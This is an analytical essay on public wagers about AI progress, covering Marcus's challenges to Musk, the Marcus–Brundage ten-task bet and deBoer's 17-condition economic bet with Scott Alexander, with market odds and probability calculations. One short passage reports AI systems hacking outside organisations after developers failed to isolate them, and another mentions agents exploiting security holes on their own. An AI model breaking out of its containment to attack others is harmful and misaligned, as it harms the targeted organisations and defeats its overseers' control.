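The closest test of whether AI can build a program from a layperson's description comes from *hurtling through 2026*. Its author's high bar for the year was for AI to turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as an admired game in that genre. Two AI models that the author consulted responded that this had clearly not happened yet, but that a lower bar had probably been cleared. They cited visual novels on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made, though the author suspects people did more than write one prompt. The high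 bar tests storytelling as much as programming, since an AI could write faultless code for a dull game and still miss it.

The result then depends on what "bug-free" means. Manifold's market on this test, which compares the AI's bugs with a human's, stood at 80% in July 2025. The market's creator later added that the AI may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once, and that it can pass on ordinary projects such as a website even if it can't write highly secure code. On those terms, AI in late 2026 looks very close to passing and may already have passed. If "bug-free" means no bugs at all, AI hasn't passed.

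### Proofs

To pass the proofs test, an AI has to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check line by line. When Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, because an AI can correctly prove something slightly different from what the author claimed.

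In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI said the results without one could contain errors. This is strong evidence that AI can produce many formal proofs of research mathematics.

This doesn't quite meet Marcus's test, which would require the AI to handle papers by other people, including badly written ones that skip steps as "obvious" or rely on results that nobody has formalised. A company that publishes its own model's work can choose which results to release and which to formalise, so a fair trial would let someone else pick the papers.

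Marcus and Brundage describe such a trial in a footnote to their bet. Judges would give the AI 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it would have to convert all 20. The proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to them with a limited amount of extra reading. This makes each paper easier but leaves no room for a single failure. If the AI succeeds on a share *s* of such papers, its chance of getting all 20 is

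*s*²⁰

when the results are independent. An AI that converts 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of the time, and it needs a success rate of about 96.6% to have an even chance.

The Manifold market on this test requires success on only 75% of new proofs. An AI that can convert 80% of papers would pass, but it would have about a 1% chance of getting 20 out of 20. Manifold's papers may also be harder, since they can use mathematics that isn't already in the libraries. Both conditions are reasonable ways to make "arbitrary" precise. Manifold traders gave the test a 70% chance in September 2024, and Metaculus had it at 90% in January 2025. Both forecasts predate OpenAI's manuscripts by well over a year.

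### Is "approximately zero" right?

In his September article, Marcus gave two reasons rather than going through the ten tasks one by one: machines still make things up, and the smartest people can write prize-worthy novels and articles. The second reason concerns the hardest tasks on the list, which have no counterpart in the offer to Musk.

Marcus had given a fuller argument in February in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. The three object to inferring general intelligence from test scores because developers increasingly train models on the tests or on very similar material, so the models can do well on the tests and fail in slightly different situations. They also describe a comparison in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models and people often gave the same rating, but the models stayed confident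 when the evidence was thin, while people held back.

This is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores, including some of those above, but a weaker reason to say that AI has solved none of the tasks. Marcus chose tests of what an AI can do, so a judge could rule on a film summary or a program without deciding whether the machine thinks as people do. The argument is more relevant to whether passing the tests would amount to AGI than to whether AI has passed them.

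The best case against Marcus uses the limit he agreed with Brundage for each task, about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for $251, and the 19-day run cost $2,600. With a budget hundreds of times larger and time to adapt the system, a team could probably already get an AI to do one or two of the ten tasks to a reasonable judge's satisfaction, most likely those involving code and proofs. Marcus can still defend his figure by taking "bug-free" and "20 out of 20" literally, and the word "approximately" also gives him some room. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

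Forecasters expect Marcus to beat Brundage. On Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance in January 2025, with 54 people forecasting, and *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave him 85.5% that November. These odds don't support "approximately zero", because Marcus wins that bet even if AI manages seven of the ten tasks, and those seven could include film, novel, code and proofs. Someone could therefore consistently back Marcus against Brundage and Musk against Marcus.

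### Musk's chances now

| Test | Evidence that AI passes | Evidence that it does not | Disputed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Forecast of 99% for success before 2030 | Best model scored 61.1%, well below people (Bamman and colleagues) | "accurately" |
| Novel | Forecasts of 96% and 99% | Models still invent things, according to Marcus | "reliably" |
| Kitchen | Robots beat a set of household challenges within months (Scientific American) | Market at 24%; Brooks on how little humanoids get done | "arbitrary" |
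| Code | 16,000-line program rebuilt for $251 (Epoch AI); the Bun port | None of 200 ProgramBench tasks fully solved (*New benchmark out*) | "bug-free" |
| Proofs | Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have Lean proofs | OpenAI chose the results; no outsider picked the papers | "arbitrary" |

Musk's side needs three passes. The chance of a pass was 99% for film on Metaculus, and Manifold prices implied 96% for the novel, 24% for the kitchen, 80% for code and 70% for proofs. If those figures are right and the results are independent, the chance of at least three passes is about 94%, close to the 96% shown on Metaculus's own question about whether more than two of the tests would be passed.

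The film figure looks too high after the results of 2026. If AI is certain to fail both the film and kitchen tests, it has to pass all three of the others, and the chance falls to about 54%, still just above the 50% needed to break even on an even-odds bet. If a strict judge instead fails it on both the film and novel tests, it has to pass the kitchen test as well as the other two, and the chance drops to about 13%.

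Treating the tests as independent is a rough assumption, since a judge who reads "accurately" strictly will probably read "reliably" strictly too. The prices for code and proofs predate the 2026 results, and both would probably be higher now. The novel, code and proofs tests involve only text, so one general-purpose model could plausibly pass all three and meet the single-system condition that Marcus added in 2024.

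Musk's side of the offer therefore looks better than it did in 2022, when no AI had shown the coding and mathematical abilities needed to win. With more than three years left, a bettor should prefer Musk's side at even odds if they could choose a neutral panel to judge the bet, but should hesitate if they had to accept Marcus as the judge, because in September 2026 he put the number of solved tasks on a closely related list at approximately zero.

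## The million-dollar offers to Musk from 2024 to 2026

In an interview on X in early April 2024 with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, Musk guessed that there would be AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, pointed out that Musk had previously expected full AGI in 2029, so he had brought his date forward by about four years.

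Musk's reasoning was mostly about hardware. He said the computing power dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, with many software breakthroughs on top. Over the 21 months to the end of 2025, computing power would multiply by about 56 if it grew tenfold every year, or by about 215 if it grew tenfold every nine months. But Musk did not say how much computing power AI would need to outthink a person, so a date can't be calculated from either figure.

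Musk also guessed that within five years the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans. Marcus wrote that he did not understand what this meant and put off discussing it. Gizmodo quoted a clearer version from the same conversation, in which Musk compared AI with "all humans working together who are also using computers". Marcus's offer covered only the guess about 2025.

The day after the interview, Marcus offered on X to bet Musk $1 million that no AGI would be able to outdo the smartest people by the end of 2025. Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million moments later, and Marcus included both sums in an open letter that ended "Are you in?"

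Musk did not answer, and Marcus reported a few days later that The Wall Street Journal had got no reply either. One of Marcus's readers had opened a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and Marcus said that 93%, himself included, thought Musk wouldn't. On most such markets, a figure like that comes from the trading price rather than a count of people, so it probably means that traders put the chance of acceptance at about 7%.

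In the open letter, Marcus gave a claim, a deadline and a sum of money, but he did not specify what test the AI would have to pass, who would judge the result or who would get the winnings. He also left open whether Musk would be making one bet for $10 million or separate bets with Marcus and Hankejh. The 2022 offer was for a twentieth of the money but included five tests and a pass mark.

### "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either"

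Marcus wrote that sentence in the same post where he reported Musk's silence. He took Musk to be claiming that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can. So to win, he and Hankejh would need only one piece of intellectual work that the very best humans could do and AI could not. Marcus thought there were probably hundreds of these, and perhaps millions.

Musk's phrase "smarter than any one human" could be a claim about overall ability, which AI could satisfy while still being worse than a good novelist at writing novels. People call a colleague the smartest person in the office without supposing that she beats everyone there at chess, tax law and crosswords. On Marcus's reading, AI has to match the best novelist, the best chess player and the best tax lawyer at once, which no human has ever done.

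Marcus said he was relying partly on "slightly clearer wording" that Musk had used in March on Joe Rogan's podcast, but Marcus may have been thinking of an X post. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records AI forecasts, lists a very similar prediction from 13 March 2024, when Musk shared a clip of Kurzweil on Rogan's show. In that post, Musk said AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year", which is no clearer about whether one failure would count against the prediction.

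To show how much AI still had to learn, Marcus listed 14 things it might do by the end of 2025. He allowed that it might manage some of them but doubted it would manage them all. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as learning a new video game within hours or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other three were writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

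Even an AI with a 95% chance of passing each of the 14 items would have only about a 49% chance of passing them all, if the results were independent. That is just too low to justify an even-odds bet. Half the items, including riding a mountain bike through a forest and cleaning an unfamiliar house, also need a vehicle or a body, so they have little to do with Musk's claim, which Marcus had just described as one about intellectual work.

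Marcus thought Musk would be foolish to accept for two reasons, which support different conclusions. The first was that Musk's claim was almost certainly false. If that was the problem, Musk had told a large audience that the claim was probable when it was not, and it was fair to ask him to back it or withdraw it. The second was that a single failure would win Marcus the bet. That would have deterred someone who sincerely expected astonishing AI in 2025 but did not expect it to be the best at everything.

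So the challenge could test whether Musk would defend the most literal reading of his sentence. It was a poor test of whether he expected very powerful AI soon, because he had a good reason to ignore the challenge even if he was sincere, and Marcus had already predicted that he would ignore it.

A challenger who wants to learn what somebody believes should offer a bet that a believer would gladly take. Marcus could have done this by changing the odds, without softening the claim. Since he was nearly certain of winning, he could have risked his $1 million against $50,000 of Musk's. Musk would then have needed only about a 5% chance of winning to break even (50,000 / 1,050,000), and anyone who had said "probably" would have found that hard to turn down. At even odds, Musk needed to be more than 50% sure of something that Marcus thought no sensible person would bet on.

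The $10 million stake would not have troubled Musk much. Morris reported that Musk was trying to raise billions for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion, and the stake was less than 0.1% of that valuation.

If Sam Harris is right, Musk also has no principled objection to betting. Harris, a writer and former friend of Musk's, says that early in the COVID-19 pandemic Musk bet him $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would have fewer than 35,000 cases. According to Fortune (2025), Harris texted Musk a few weeks later, when the country had recorded 35,000 deaths, and got no reply. Musk would have needed to be 99.9% sure of winning to break even. If the story is true, he once accepted far worse odds than Marcus was offering, and Marcus had some reason to worry about being paid.

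### How the 2025 deadline passed

Musk made another forecast at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024. He expected AI to do "anything that any human can do", "possibly" within a year or two. Marcus replied in his newsletter that his offer of a million dollars "on this nonsense stands". Mind Matters reprinted the remark in *AI analyst Gary Marcus calls out Elon Musk on AI hokum*.

The terms Musk would have been accepting are unclear. The April offer ran to the end of 2025, but the new forecast stretched to October 2026, so both men could have been right. Musk had also replaced "probably" with "possibly", and thinking something is possible is no reason to bet on it at even odds. On the other hand, "anything that any human can do" is closer to what Marcus had taken him to mean in April, and it seems to include physical work. Marcus needed a new deadline if he meant to bet on this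 forecast. Musk's latest remark had little bearing on the old bet, if that was the one Marcus meant.

In September 2025 Musk said for the first time that Grok 5 had a chance of reaching AGI, adding, "Never thought that before," according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says xAI has a chance to reach AGI*. A month later he put the probability at "10% and rising", Teslarati's *Grok 5 now has a 10% chance of becoming world's first AGI* reported, though he also made firmer remarks about the same model.

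Those numbers concern one model from one company, and another laboratory could have reached AGI first. They still don't fit well with an even chance of AI smarter than any human within the year. A 10% chance that an unreleased model would reach AGI would not have reassured someone who had bet $1 million on AGI arriving by 31 December.

Nobody had accepted the offer by the end of the year, so nobody had to rule on it. A judge would almost certainly have found for Marcus. In *Promises are cheap*, he cited the Remote Labor Index for December 2025, which by his summary found that AI could do only 2.5% of the tasks people do online. The index doesn't measure intelligence directly, since a very clever AI might still be bad at finishing paid work. But on Marcus's terms one failure was enough, and on the looser reading it is hard to see how something smarter than any human could fail at 97.5% of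 the jobs. Boys Who Cried AI lists the prediction as closed and incorrect.

The outcome was clear because AI was still a long way from meeting the claim. If the result had been closer, the lack of a judge would have mattered. One reader of Marcus's newsletter anticipated this, writing that by the end of 2025 "halfway reasonable people" might be arguing that AGI had arrived. The reader thought Marcus would recognise real AGI, but worried more about how Marcus would get Musk to admit that something was not AGI, and suggested an objective benchmark.

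People who bet on prediction markets don't have this difficulty, because the market sets the rules before anyone trades. They also don't need Musk to accept the bet. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money*, describes David Bensoussan, who has made more than $36,000 on Polymarket by betting against Musk's predictions, including one that Tesla would launch its "unsupervised" self-driving software by the end of 2025.

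In another Polymarket contract, traders bet on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service before July 2025. Musk called it a "money-making opportunity" and the odds tripled to about 40%, but only a service open to the general public qualified under the rules, and Tesla did not have one until well after July. Traders who trusted Musk without reading the rules lost money. Marcus's million-dollar offer had no written rule about what counted, so he would have had nothing to cite if Musk had accepted and then insisted that some new model qualified.

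### From the end of 2025 to the end of 2027

Musk made his next big forecast in an exchange about hacking with Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. Rauch had been posting about AI agents that could exploit security holes on their own, and he told Musk that people were "almost running out of 'but it can't do this one other thing'". On 31 August 2026 Musk answered that AI would be able to do anything digital, meaning anything "that doesn't require shaping atoms", at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

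Two days later, Marcus printed Musk's 2024 forecast in his newsletter as if it were new, apologised for the mix-up and then gave the new one. He thought Musk had simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus's renewed million-dollar offer had gone unanswered for at most two days by then, so this silence was much weaker evidence than the earlier silence of more than two years.

Marcus is mostly right about the date. Over about 29 months, Musk moved his deadline back two years, so the wait shrank only from 21 months to 16. But Musk also changed the claim, excluding physical work and writing "anything" with no "guess" or "probably". By Musk's own standard, a single digital task that people still do better than AI at the end of 2027 would now prove him wrong. In 2024, Marcus had to supply the idea that one failure would refute Musk.

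This makes the renewed offer fairer and also easier for Marcus to win. He still needed somebody to decide what counts as a digital task and how far above human level counts as superhuman. In his September article, he names the sum but no test or judge.

Musk changed his wording again within weeks. By 23 September, he was predicting that AI would outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). An AI that did so in mid-2028 would fit this prediction, but Musk would have lost if he had accepted a bet with a deadline at the end of 2027.

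| When Musk spoke | What AI would do | By when | Is physical work included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Unclear |
| October 2024 | Do anything that any human can do | Possibly within a year or two | Yes, read literally |
| 31 August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | No |
| September 2026 | Outperform humans in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Yes, read literally |
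| 22 November 2026 | Be superintelligent | Already | Unclear |

### When Musk said it had already happened

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture. The next day Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence. On 22 November he replied to a post about it by the commentator Liv Boeree, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming everyone to the singularity. El Cronista describes the singularity as a hypothetical point when AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technological development.

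LeCun replied the same day. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he said that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while AI still could not drive in all conditions after billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson, and that self-driving cars were already carrying passengers more safely than human drivers do. One user thought it was irrelevant whether those cars reach "level 5", the industry's term for a car that needs no human in any conditions.

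In 2024 Musk said that AI would pass human intelligence around the end of 2025. He and Marcus disagreed about the future, so time would give them new evidence even if the terms of a bet were badly drafted. In November 2026 Musk and LeCun disagreed about whether superintelligence already existed, and both had the same evidence. LeCun did not dispute the proof but thought it was not enough. They differed over which abilities an AI needs to count as "superintelligence", and NDTV notes that researchers have not agreed on a threshold. The outcome of a bet on whether superintelligence existed that day would have depended on the judge's definition.

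Musk did not define superintelligence in his earlier posts. In August he expected AI to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. If that is what he meant by superintelligence in November, he was claiming it had arrived more than a year early, and he should have been able to name a model that met that standard, but he named none. If he meant only that AI had beaten every human at something very difficult, his November claim was much weaker than the August forecast and could be true even if the forecast failed.

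At a conference in October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that some models were already superhuman in particular fields but struggled with things that people find easy. He said superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. So he could have accepted that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and still expected superintelligence to come later.

LeCun's examples have a similar weakness. Driving and what cats do take place in the physical world, which Musk had excluded in August. The examples count heavily against Musk's wording in Riyadh, "anything that any human can do", but hardly at all against "anything digital".

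Claims that AGI or the singularity had arrived had been accumulating since the summer. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reported in August that Musk had pointed to AI systems hacking outside organisations and solving open problems in mathematics. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, attributed one of the hacking incidents to "incompetence on both sides", because the developers had not isolated the AI properly. He and Musk agreed that the break-in had happened, so a bet on whether AI could hack a company would not have settled their argument.

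Musk and LeCun could return to a question that can be settled by naming something AI cannot yet do and setting a date for it. Level 5 driving by the end of 2028 would be a suitable bet, though the result would be better evidence about self-driving cars than about superintelligence.

### The bet that Miles Brundage accepted

Marcus made a bet with Brundage in December 2024, eight months after the offer to Musk. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would manage eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027.

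Many of the tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage came from the challenge to Musk. Of the 14 tasks on Marcus's April list, the two men dropped the seven that need a vehicle or a body and kept the other seven, some with changes. They added novels, code and mathematical proofs, which Marcus had used in his 2022 offer. So Brundage accepted a revised version of the challenge Musk had ignored, at much worse odds. He needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Musk would have needed 50%.

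The pass mark explains much of this. If someone in 2024 gave AI a 90% chance on each of the ten tasks, and the results were independent, the chance of at least eight passes would be about 93%, slightly more than Brundage's bet requires. The chance of ten passes would be about 35%, well below the 50% that an even-odds bet requires. That person should accept Brundage's bet and decline an even-odds bet that a single failure would lose, even though the odds in the second bet look much better.

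Brundage's side of the bet is still hard to win. The list includes the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, and an AI that failed all three could score at most seven, which is too few to win. The AI therefore has to do at least one thing that only a handful of people can do. One reader thought those three tasks verged on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

Brundage and Marcus had also agreed in writing beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so neither can easily lose and then say that the tasks had nothing to do with AGI. Marcus and Musk had no such agreement, and had never discussed whether "smarter than any one human" allowed for exceptions.

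Musk might well have ignored even a perfectly drafted offer. He was raising billions for an AI company and had shown no interest in discussing terms with Marcus since 2022. Brundage, by contrast, was a policy researcher who wanted a trackable test of views he had already published, and he helped draft the bet. He and Marcus said they meant it as a contribution to public discussion, not a way of making money.

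Marcus had a good chance in September 2026 to find out whether Musk would accept the bet. Musk's latest forecast was that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which is also the deadline of Marcus's bet with Brundage. The ten tasks in that bet are all digital, so if the forecast came true, AI could do all ten, and Musk would need only eight to win. If Musk was 60% confident in his forecast, he would have at least a 60% chance of winning with a fair panel, enough to make an even-odds bet worthwhile. Marcus mentioned the ten tasks in his article that week as evidence of how little AI had achieved, but he did not say that he had offered them to Musk as terms.

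## Freddie deBoer's 2026 offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 at even odds that the US economy would still be basically "normal" on 14 February 2029. He defined this by 17 conditions on jobs, output, prices, profits and inequality. DeBoer would have won if all 17 held on that date, and Alexander if any failed. None of the conditions mentions AI, whereas Marcus's offers to Musk were about what AI would be able to do.

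It is odd for deBoer to propose a dated forecast, because he objects to forecasts. In the same post, he wrote that he would take extreme claims about AI seriously once somebody could show him the effects, and summed up his rule as "Show, don't tell, prove, don't predict." He argued that people who make extraordinary claims carry the burden of proof, and that the safest assumption is that tomorrow will be mostly like today. He thought that commentators he otherwise respected, such as Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, were wrongly putting the burden on doubters. According to his subtitle, he was offering a bet because nothing else would get anybody to take scepticism seriously.

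DeBoer chose Alexander partly because Alexander had put his name to *AI 2027* and had long been interested in prediction markets.

DeBoer complained that people can keep redefining AGI, but he also made a positive argument for using economic data, which Kling quotes. If AI is about to revolutionise everything, the effects should be visible in the statistics as mass unemployment, exploding productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or an extreme concentration of wealth. If none of these shows up, deBoer thinks the promoters were wrong, however clever the software has become.

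### The 17 conditions

Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces deBoer's full list of conditions. A companion market, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, lets people trade on each condition separately. The last column shows the companion market's prices in April 2026, in the same order as the conditions.

| Group | deBoer wins only if | Chance of each, April 2026 |
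|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force; no official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 89%, 87%, 71% |
| Output | Real GDP is within −30% to +35% of its February 2026 level; productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 86%, 78% |
| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 share index is within −60% to +225% of its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 87%, 89% |
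| Companies | The median profit margin in the Fortune 500 is between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 88%, 91% |
| White-collar work | Jobs in professional and business services are down by at most 35%; jobs in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing together are down by at most 45%; median real pay in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school | 87%, 85%, 92%, 87% |
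| Inequality | The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal incomes) to 1, is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean | 92%, 85%, 87%, 89% |

Most of these limits are very wide. US unemployment was below 5% when deBoer wrote, so it could more than triple without making him lose the bet. Over three years, GDP would have to grow by about 10.5% a year to exceed its upper limit, or shrink by about 11% a year to fall below its lower one.

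Four of the conditions have both an upper and a lower limit, so an AI boom or an AI slump would count as disruption. This is fair to Alexander, because people who expect AI to transform the economy disagree about which it will bring.

A commenter under Kling's post, evidently deBoer, explained why he had set the unemployment threshold at 18%. To readers who had told him he could never lose at that figure, he answered that he thought the whole point was that AI would soon put many people out of work, and that unemployment had reached 15% "just 5 years ago" for reasons unrelated to AI. He said he had struggled to find thresholds that some other catastrophe would not trip. TBPN Digest attributes the 15% to the 2008 financial crisis, but unemployment peaked at about 10% after that crisis and came close to 15% in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic.

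A war or a new pandemic could cost deBoer $5,000 regardless of what AI did, so he had to set limits wide enough that an ordinary disaster wouldn't break them. Wider limits also allowed AI to cause more disruption without breaking any of them.

Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, has one of the tighter limits, 20% growth over three years, or about 6.3% a year. TBPN Digest gives 2.7% for 2025 and an average of 1.4% over the past decade, so growth would have to more than double from its 2025 rate and stay there to reach the limit. The 35% limit on GDP growth matters little by comparison, because productivity would almost certainly pass its limit first. For GDP to rise by 35% while productivity rose by only 20%, Americans would have to work about 12% more hours, and an AI boom is unlikely to cause that.

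deBoer expects nothing of the kind. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, he pointed out that the internet and the smartphone changed how people live and left productivity growth about where it had been in the mid-1990s. He skips over a faster stretch in between, from about 1995 to 2004, which economists usually credit to computers. But productivity grew by only around 3% a year even then, so a repeat of the computer boom would leave him well inside his own limits.

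The date is also a problem. deBoer wants every condition to be true on 14 February 2029, but the government will not have measured all of them by then. It reports GDP quarterly and normally publishes a year's household incomes the following September, so the newest income figures available that day would be for 2027. The two men would have had to agree to wait for newer data or use the old data, though with limits this wide the choice would probably not change the winner.

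### One occupation among hundreds

The condition most likely to make deBoer lose the bet is that no occupational category used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency that counts American jobs, may lose half its jobs. He did not say how broad a category he meant. The bureau sorts jobs into 22 major groups, such as healthcare support, and divides these into more than 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators.

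The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each category has a one in a thousand chance of halving within three years, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of 22 groups halves is then about 2%. For 800 occupations it is

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

So deBoer could be nearly safe on this condition or more likely than not to lose on it, depending on the meaning of a word he left undefined. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and it is surely too low for some occupations. A trader on Manifold singled out interpreters and translators as already very vulnerable to AI.

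Readers quickly noticed the problem with the job-category condition. Kling thought it might have been rash, because some tiny sub-category could drop from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. *zeshen's shortform* sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. On Manifold, one user assumed that "category" meant the major groups, and another replied that in the bureau's manual it means the small ones.

One critic on Manifold, who refused to trade on the market, called the terms "self-contradictory" because the wrong man could win. DeBoer would win if GDP grew by just under 35% in three years, even though such growth would be unprecedented and would bear out Alexander's view of AI. Alexander would win if one small occupation collapsed while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, which would bear out deBoer's view. "Self-contradictory" is too strong, because the right man would win in the most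 likely futures, deBoer if the economy is dull and Alexander if there is mass unemployment. But the critic is right about the occupations, and deBoer could have fixed that problem by adding a minimum size.

### What the market price implied

Manifold put deBoer's chance of winning on his original terms at 60% on 18 February and 61% five days later. Kling's estimate was also about 60%.

If that is right, Alexander should expect to win $5,000 four times in ten and lose it six times in ten:

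0.4 × $5,000 − 0.6 × $5,000 = −$1,000.

Accepting would have cost Alexander $1,000 on average. To expect to break even, he had to believe there was at least a 50% chance that at least one of the 17 conditions would fail within three years.

Opinions about the price varied. One automated account, which another user identified as running on Claude Opus 4.6, posted that deBoer's chance should be 85 to 90% because AI had barely moved the official productivity figures. The other user found it interesting that AI models keep predicting such small effects from AI. A third trader placed a large standing order to bet against deBoer whenever the price reached 66%, and offered to bet more if anyone wanted it.

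The overall price looks strange next to the prices of the separate conditions. Most of them are close to 90%. If 17 conditions each have a 90% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9¹⁷ ≈ 17%.

Multiplying the actual April prices, including the low ones for productivity and occupations, gives only about 8%, but traders put the chance of all the conditions being met at around 60%.

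Part of the explanation is that economic statistics move together. A depression would raise unemployment and lower both wages and share prices, while in a stable economy all three would stay within their limits. If the 17 conditions were as closely linked as possible, all of them would hold whenever the least likely one did, and deBoer's chance would be 71%, the price of the occupational condition. The overall price of 61% is much closer to 71% than to 8%.

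The gap also reflects how long traders must tie up their money, not just how closely the conditions are linked. A trader who bets that the Gini coefficient will stay below 0.60 has to tie up a stake for almost three years to earn about 9%. Few people bother, so the price can stay at 92% even if nearly everyone regards the outcome as certain. One trader thought that no condition had more than a one in a thousand chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupations.

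Suppose that the 15 safest conditions really have a 99% chance each, and that the prices for productivity and occupations are right. Then the chance that all 17 hold, with no link between them at all, is

0.99¹⁵ × 0.78 × 0.71 ≈ 48%.

On those assumptions, most of the gap disappears even before accounting for correlation. The overall price is also from February, while the separate ones are from April. Both sets of prices do support the conclusion that the bet would mostly have depended on two of the 17 conditions, productivity and occupations. The 18% unemployment figure, which got most of the attention, mattered much less.

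### "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game"

Alexander gave two reasons for his answer, as quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. He thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by the early 2030s, and that AI might then need a few more years to affect the economy profoundly.

The quotation confirms TBPN Digest's second-hand report that Alexander countered with ten years. Precariat Musings describes this as accepting the wager on the condition that it run longer, but deBoer could still refuse.

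deBoer took it as a retreat. He accused AI's promoters of a "motte-and-bailey", an argument in which somebody makes an extravagant claim and then, under pressure, defends a more modest one as if it were the same. (The name comes from a kind of medieval castle, whose defenders used the open courtyard in peacetime and withdrew to a fortified mound under attack.) In this case the extravagant claim is that AI is about to upend the economy, and the modest one is that it will do so at some point in the next decade. "If you really believe these things, 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure," he told his interviewers.

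Some people had made such claims. TBPN Digest reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had said half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Precariat Musings quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicting that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone confident of either prediction should have readily accepted deBoer's terms. If Suleyman had answered with 2036, he would have struggled to rebut the charge.

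But deBoer made the offer to Alexander, who had said neither of these things. The charge holds only if Alexander had earlier claimed that disruption on this scale was likely by 2029.

### Alexander's probabilities

Alexander published the fullest statement of his views, *My AI Opinions* (2026), four months after the offer, so deBoer could not have consulted it. In it, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 25% figure that others attribute to him is therefore accurate if they use his definition, which requires no physical work.

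He separates the arrival of AGI from its use. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. Companies have to adopt the technology and fit it to their work, and regulators may delay it. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through workplaces, and AI has so far spread faster, so his median estimate for the gap is ten years. He sees a 25% chance that it will be shorter than three years, mainly because AGI might help companies install it.

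With those figures, anybody can check whether he should have taken the bet. By February 2029 the chance of AGI would be about 29%, on a straight line between his figures for 2027 and 2034. The gap would also have to be shorter than three years, because less time than that remained. If the two are independent, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by deBoer's deadline is at most

0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 7%.

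They may well be linked. If AI improves very quickly by helping to build its successors, AGI could come early and spread fast. But even the closest possible link could not raise the figure above 25%, the chance that the gap is shorter than three years, and an even-odds bet requires more than 50%.

Alexander could also win with much less disruption than that, since he needed only one condition to fail. Suppose that AI doing half of all knowledge work would certainly break at least one of them. If he gave that a 7% chance, he would still have to believe there was about a 46% chance of a condition failing even if AI did not get that far. He could reasonably believe this only if "category" covered hundreds of small occupations. He would then have been betting on what happened to the interpreters, which was not what the two men disagreed about.

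Alexander could honestly say he expected AGI in the early 2030s and still decline an even-odds bet on 2029. Given his published figures, he had to decline unless he was willing to win on a technicality.

Alexander denies having changed his mind since *AI 2027*. A footnote to his June post quotes things he wrote around the time the scenario appeared, when he gave events a "like 20%" chance of moving that fast and put his own median in the later 2020s or early 2030s. On this evidence, he already held the long dates before deBoer's offer and did not adopt them in response to it.

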